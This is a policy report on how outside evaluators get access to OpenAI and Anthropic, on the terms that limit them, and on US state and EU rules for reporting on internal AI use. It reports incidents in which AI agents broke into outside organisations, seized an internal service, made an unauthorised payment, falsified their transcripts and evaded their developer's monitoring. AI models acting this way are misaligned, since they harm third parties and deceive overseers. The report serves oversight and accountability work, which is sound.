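Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it usually does, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

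OpenAI's position is compatible with its September promise, since narrow redactions still allow editorial independence. Anthropic's is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a company that can block a report has editorial control over it. If Anthropic is concerned that an inexperienced evaluator might misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal a secret, it could comment on a draft and redact secrets without having a right to block the report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, the organisation with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic would also have the least freedom to criticise it.

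Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. One person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a company may want to keep a model's design secret, but the design also affects how much of the model's reasoning a monitor can read.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would limit such conflicts in their paper on embedded assessments. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would receive anything else they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable,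 and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

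| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records of monitoring | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model from that run | One run; a second assessment, on monitoring, depends on further agreement |
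| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Whether this amounts to "employee-level access" depends on the employee, since OpenAI's sales staff presumably can't read training data either. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison, with a senior alignment researcher. Such a researcher could choose what to investigate, follow a surprising result into another part of the company and ask almost anyone about it.

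Apollo Research comes closest to full access in the range of material it will receive. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal the subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI will share material including relevant code, datasets, and the reasoning and rewards recorded in training runs.

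OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because an embarrassing fact can also be one that OpenAI is allowed to withhold. This problem could arise with Apollo's question about whether a model's reasoning reveals its misbehavior, if the answer depends on a confidential design.

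Apollo has even less freedom in its conversations with staff. It can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI decides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list. If an engineer outside that list told an Apollo researcher at lunch that her team had ignored an alert, she would probably say nothing more if she wanted to keep her name from her employer.

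Apollo can publish what approved staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it would also give the company a say over evidence that might embarrass it. However, according to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

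METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it studies. A senior researcher at OpenAI would have similar freedom, but could also look at other runs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

METR had published its proposals to developers in October, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It asked to study three subjects. The first was a developer's internal incidents and whether training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The second was whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third was how much AI speeds up the developer's research. OpenAI's agreement covers part of the first subject. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary understanding about an assessment of monitoring, which is part of the second. OpenAI's announcement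 does not describe a METR assessment of research speed.

Of the four evaluators, **Transluce** is the most explicit about the limits of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

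The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for anyone studying internal AI use. Transluce will test at least one such model but can report publicly only on released models, which outsiders can already study in part. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, first through OpenAI's executives and then directly. An ordinary employee might well lack such a formal route to the board.

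**Goodfire** may have unusually deep technical access, since it will analyse the internal activity of models in training. But OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings could make OpenAI's models safer, but they are less suited to helping the public judge whether OpenAI is managing those models well.

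### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could use the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff are important because they help evaluators find out what they have overlooked. Evaluators who read only the documents they request are unlikely to discover problems that nobody has written down.

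thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had given this as the main reason for embedded evaluators. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also found the terms unacceptable, and argued that they make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. Their dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to be critical, but Transluce agrees with them on the central point about access.

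OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. This access goes well beyond testing through an API.

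The company also has reasons to treat evaluators differently from employees. An employee who leaks a secret may lose her job and shares, while an evaluator might be working at a competitor a few months later. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for this reason. The risk of leaks is a fair reason to limit access, but it applied equally in September, when Altman made his promise without mentioning it in the remarks the press quoted.

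The agreements therefore gave outside researchers significantly more access, but less than Altman promised. thezvi, one of the sharper critics, also considered the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable. He and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin would be content with the programme as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Providing that access would be some evidence that OpenAI meant the first phase as a start.

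EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Narrow access weakens negative findings more than positive ones. Apollo could show that a model was secretly weakening its own safeguards even if it saw only a small part of OpenAI's records. But if it finds nothing, the behaviour might still have occurred in a model or a month outside the agreement. The pilot can therefore provide stronger grounds for public alarm than for reassurance, which should give OpenAI a reason to widen the access if it is confident in its models.

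METR has meanwhile gone further with Anthropic, publishing an assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. NPR reports that the findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation. The assessment shows that an evaluator can publish uncomfortable findings about a developer it depends on for access. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations.

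### What evaluators do to stay welcome

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it free computing power and access to unreleased models, and it has written that both create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR found in METR's disclosures that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

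Some of these ties are hard to avoid. NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of evaluation. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will often have met through work. A rule against any personal connection might leave a company with evaluators who don't understand its systems.

Evaluators have acknowledged that their need for developers' goodwill has affected what they write. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this concern shaped their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR had made a similar admission about the *Frontier Risk Report*, where it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

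Their concern was reasonable, because the public would have learned less overall if a harsh report had persuaded every developer to refuse the next inquiry. But readers can't see how much an evaluator gave up for future access, and the evaluator can't easily tell either. METR may have softened only the tone, or it may have dropped a criticism that another researcher would have considered important.

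METR's choice of models to evaluate has closely followed its access to them. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Evaluators can therefore study openly available models without a company's cooperation, but that doesn't help them study agents inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

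Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill are also poorly placed to refuse terms that limit how thoroughly they can work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It scaled back its plans to fit, then received four days. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for disclosing evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

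SecureBio could have declined, but OpenAI might then have released the model with no outside test of that kind, or found a less demanding evaluator. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had, so readers can discount the results accordingly. Transluce will use the same standard for its report on OpenAI. Such disclosures don't give evaluators more time or access, but they make it harder for a company to present a hurried test as a thorough one.

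### Who still has no access

The evaluators in these arrangements come from a handful of nonprofits and companies, and none represents a university. All the on-site work has been at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's February and March assessment, but xAI, for example, did not appear in it.

Academics were asking for better conditions before embedded evaluators were publicly promised. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes second-party evaluators, who are under contract to a developer, from third-party researchers, who are independent. By that definition, METR and Apollo were second-party evaluators when they worked under agreements with OpenAI, although developers and the press usually call them third-party.

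Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, warned that companies' terms of service can discourage independent researchers from studying even public models. A ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" could cover ordinary research methods. The centre recommended a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules of engagement.

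A safe harbour would protect an academic who sends a public model thousands of test requests, but it would not let her examine an internal agent's permissions or read the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring. She could ask METR what it found, but METR's agreements limit what it can tell her. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent.

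Academics would also find the conditions for embedded work hard to accept. A doctoral student needs publications and might not want to spend months on results that a company can redact. Cooling-off periods could stop her from taking a job at a competing developer afterwards. If a company has the right to approve each team member, as OpenAI does with Transluce's team, it can reject a known critic by citing confidentiality, without having to convince anyone outside the company.

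Admitting more people would increase the risk of leaks, and a company can't host every researcher who is curious about its agents. But it could let a second team check one important result from the first, or give several universities the same redacted transcripts, so that researchers could at least argue about the same evidence. For now, an academic who doubts METR's conclusion about rogue deployments can examine its reasoning and public sources, but can't repeat its tests on the internal models or read the companies' answers to its questionnaire.

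## What must developers report by law, and can researchers read it?

Academics can't read what developers told METR in confidence. The reports that governments require might contain similar information, but most of it goes to a government office, and outside researchers can read very little of it. California already makes large developers report on the dangers of their internal AI use, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU has its own rules.

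### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not the developer has released it. The bill's main duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect, and Illinois adopted them in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

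The table's last column relies on Kwon and Casper's reading of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Yes | Probably, but the boundaries are untested |
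| What must developers report? | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a yearly outside audit | A safety framework; a detailed report on each model placed on the market; serious incidents |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incidents and audits also go to the attorney general | EU regulators |
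| From when? | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Can the public or researchers read it? | Safety framework: yes. Summaries and incident reports: no. Anonymised incident totals from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028 | The same, plus redacted audits; totals by 2029 | Not the detailed model reports |

The state laws all concern catastrophic risk and use the same threshold as SB 53's whistleblower protections (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). If an internal agent regularly spoiled research results, the harm would probably fall below that threshold, even if the next model was less safe as a result.

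The most useful public document is the safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that California's bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. New York requires somewhat more, since developers there must describe their practices "in detail". Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep the framework vague.

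The state laws also require a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but they define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A model that only the company's staff use therefore needs no such report. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so an embedded evaluator could spend months testing a model that has no public report.

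The summaries of internal risk come closest to what researchers want, but they are confidential, and no state specifies what the underlying assessments must contain. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. A company could presumably comply without reporting how many agents it runs or what permissions they have.

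Developers also have some control over when they report. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one it chooses, while in New York the state office must agree to the change. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies consider whether to seek an agreement to report less often.

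California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that counts as large. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

### Which incidents developers must report

The three states use the same list of "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
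- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a foreign state stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fall under the first item on California's list. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model, so the developer might have to report the theft in Europe but not in California.

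OpenAI's agents killed nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the fourth item could apply. Some of the agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which looks like deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, or that the danger was never close to catastrophic. A regulator might answer that agents able to break into another company while evading their developer's controls show the kind of risk the legislature had in mind. The wording allows both readings. The unauthorised cryptocurrency payment that OpenAI disclosed in October would be much harder to fit into the list.

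A records request wouldn't reveal whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

The deadlines would have done little to speed up the slowest disclosures of 2026. Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins six days after finding them, which is within California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. Most of the delay came before the company noticed the break-ins. None of the state laws expressly requires a company to search old transcripts for missed incidents.

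New York's deadline begins earlier in some cases, because the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company's staff have seen the evidence but not understood it, the state could argue that the deadline has already passed. For example, OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service.

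Each state's reporting form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The form doesn't have to cover the model's name, the safeguards that were active, or the number of similar runs that went well. Members of the public can use the form too, so a researcher who discovers an incident can report it to the state, but she has no right to see the reports that others submit.

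### Internal use under EU law

The EU rules are harder to apply because they combine a law about AI systems with special duties for the general-purpose models inside them. The law covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper take to include internal use in the EU. It exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption would cover a model built to study deception, for instance, but not one that speeds up the development of a commercial product.

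The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market. Internal models aren't for sale, but one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would meet this condition, since a company has to connect them to tools and its own infrastructure before they can do much work.

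Kwon and Casper also write that EU regulators mainly receive a high-level framework for internal-only systems, because the detailed reports are required only for models placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the developer should owe a detailed report on it too. Regulators or courts will have to settle whether developers owe detailed reports on models they use only internally.

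The detailed report is valuable because Measure 7.1 of the Code, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires the developer to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This applies even when an engineer uses a publicly sold model to rewrite training code. But the measure doesn't specify how much detail to give, and Charnock and colleagues classify these reports as non-public.

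### The first gap: when does internal use count?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper analyzed the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

California and New York require a developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither state's law defines "extensively". Suppose 40 employees try a new model for two weeks, and three months later 4,000 employees rely on it every day. The use became extensive at some point in between, but the laws don't specify whether to measure the number of users, the amount of computing or the importance of the work.

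This word appears only in the rule about what the framework must describe, so Kwon and Casper overstate its role when they treat it as the threshold that triggers regulatory duties for internal use. The separate duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. The ambiguity therefore affects when a company has to review its safeguards more than whether it has to report. A bigger weakness of the reporting duty may be that the company largely decides when to make an assessment and what to examine.

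New York's Department of Financial Services could close this gap by defining "extensively", although the amended RAISE Act doesn't require it to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act gives the department broad power to make rules, which California's law doesn't give its own agency. California's Department of Technology must review each year how SB 53 defines the models and developers subject to the law, but it doesn't have to review the meaning of internal use.

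New York's law also has a geographic limit, so a developer that runs an internal model using only servers and staff in other states could argue that the law doesn't apply to that model.

The proposed federal act has a more serious gap in its scope. The penalty Kwon and Casper discuss for withholding information the government requests is a ban on deploying the system. The bill defines deployment as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that never released its system could ignore the requests without breaking the ban.

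Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to better define which systems the duties cover. The duties could depend on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. Or they could begin once a system has used a set amount of computing power. Judging a system by what it does is closer to the danger but relies on the company's own description. A computing threshold is easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless systems that do a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

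### The second gap: systems that change between reports

Product safety law is usually written for products that stay much the same after they are assessed, but internal AI systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and builds into new workflows throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company doesn't have to report an update if it considered each change minor. The next scheduled summary may mention the change but need not include the underlying test results.

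At OpenAI, seven weeks passed between the first sighting of an agents' message board and the end of the Hugging Face attack. If summaries were due every three months, the entire sequence could have fallen between two of them.

The EU Code handles change better because it requires developers to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially. Its examples include giving the model access to more tools or more computing power when it is used. But the developer decides whether a change is material, so a series of small changes may never trigger an update.

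Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could require a new assessment when a model shows a particular ability, such as sophisticated deception, or when a company starts using it for a high-stakes task. Companies might then train their models to do well on these assessments. Regulators could also require continuous logs of changes and inspect them from time to time, but they would need staff who understand them. None of the state laws requires such assessments or logs, and Illinois's yearly audit is even less frequent than the summaries.

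### The third gap: regulators depend on what companies tell them

A regulator usually learns about an internal system only if the developer, an employee or a victim reports it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system to show that it has authority over that system, but needs the authority to get the facts.

New York's law will require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. Illinois will require yearly registration from January 2027. Both states will publish the list of registered companies, but registration doesn't reveal which models a company uses internally or how capable they are.

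Even when a company reports, the regulator receives only the company's summary. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be honest, but the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. To prove that a summary was misleading, a state would need the evidence behind it.

Illinois has gone furthest in answering this objection. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 7 July, six months after Kwon and Casper published their analysis. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls independent verification the law's significant new requirement. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the law's rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries.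 The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

The audit should also cover the ban on false statements, which is in the same part of the law. If a company had claimed that its monitors check every internal agent, an auditor could compare the claim with the logs. But the audit would check compliance rather than study danger directly, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the law, so an auditor could approve a company's paperwork without searching for unreported incidents.

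Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report. The Illinois General Assembly gave state officials the right to see only the redacted version, so they might know little more about sensitive findings than the public does. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This requirement is stricter than the terms OpenAI agreed on with METR and Redwood for their October review, which prevented the evaluators from independently disclosing redactions.

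Before the Illinois law was signed, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. California also passed a law on AI auditors in 2026, so Akerman's assessment may be out of date.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill and has no legal force. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as part of their draft Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

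According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, which is broad enough to include internal use. Whether the requirements cover internal use would depend largely on how the bill defines deployment, as the problem with the earlier federal bill shows.

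The FRONTIER Act would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, to avoid what its sponsors call a patchwork of state rules. It could therefore replace some state duties before researchers have seen any results from them. The state laws could also be challenged under an executive order by President Trump, which directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

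The companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported that month. A court could not fine a company for breaking it, though the company might suffer bad publicity.

### What researchers will be able to read

California's Office of Emergency Services is the first state agency required to produce incident totals. It must report them to the legislature and the governor every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, notes that the report will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

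A developer that sends California a summary every three months from January 2026 will have sent about four by the end of the year. California's yearly report covers only incidents, so it need not include anything from these summaries. The reports in New York and Illinois must also include any information that the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so either office could publish, for instance, how many developers had found serious weaknesses in their internal monitoring.

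If the first California report listed three critical safety incidents, two of them from internal use, a researcher would learn that such incidents happen. She couldn't calculate a rate without the number of runs, and she couldn't compare companies. If New York then reported two incidents in 2028 and Illinois reported two in 2029, she might not be able to tell whether the states had reported six separate incidents from internal use or the same two three times. Researchers who rely on news databases already have this problem with duplicates, and anonymising the reports would make it harder to solve.

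A researcher could request the confidential documents under freedom of information laws, but all three states have exempted them. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the Act, but section 1422 is what requires developers to send the summaries. A researcher could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court might well treat the wrong section number as a drafting mistake, though, and the state could still rely on other exemptions.

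### Proposals for wider access

Charnock and colleagues want to expand arrangements for sharing sensitive details with trusted outsiders. In one such arrangement, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions about the risk of sabotage. Kwon and Casper discuss trusted intermediaries that could examine confidential material for the government, such as an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy.

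Both proposals would improve oversight, but neither would give academics the right to read reports that a state already holds. To grant that right, legislators would have to let a state office approve qualified researchers and show them the summaries and incident reports under confidentiality rules. The current laws don't provide for this. New York may forward both kinds of document to other government bodies. California expressly allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports, and Illinois only for incident reports. All three states require officials to restrict access to the internal-use reports even within government.

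The main objection to giving researchers access is the risk of leaks. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Kwon and Casper write that intermediaries need secure facilities, expert staff and procedures that protect trade secrets, which are complex to set up. But they point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have managed similar problems.

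Illinois already allows private auditors to read sensitive material under strict conditions. A developer may require its auditor to work on the company's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. A state could let approved researchers read documents in its own offices under the same restrictions. The work would be slow and inconvenient, and the researchers would still need permission to publish anything specific, but several teams could at least check each other's interpretations of the same documents.

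Developers might also write blander summaries if they knew that academics would read them. Delaying researchers' access by a year or two would reduce this problem, since a weakness is less embarrassing once the company has fixed it. But the delay would also make the information less useful, because internal systems change quickly.

Access to the reports would be more useful if they contained more detail. From the current summaries, an approved researcher might learn that a company considers the risk from its internal agents low, but not how many agents it runs or how often its monitors miss something. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data and methods along with the summaries, which would let researchers check a developer's conclusions. Such reports would also be more useful to thieves and competitors, so legislators would probably have to restrict access further.
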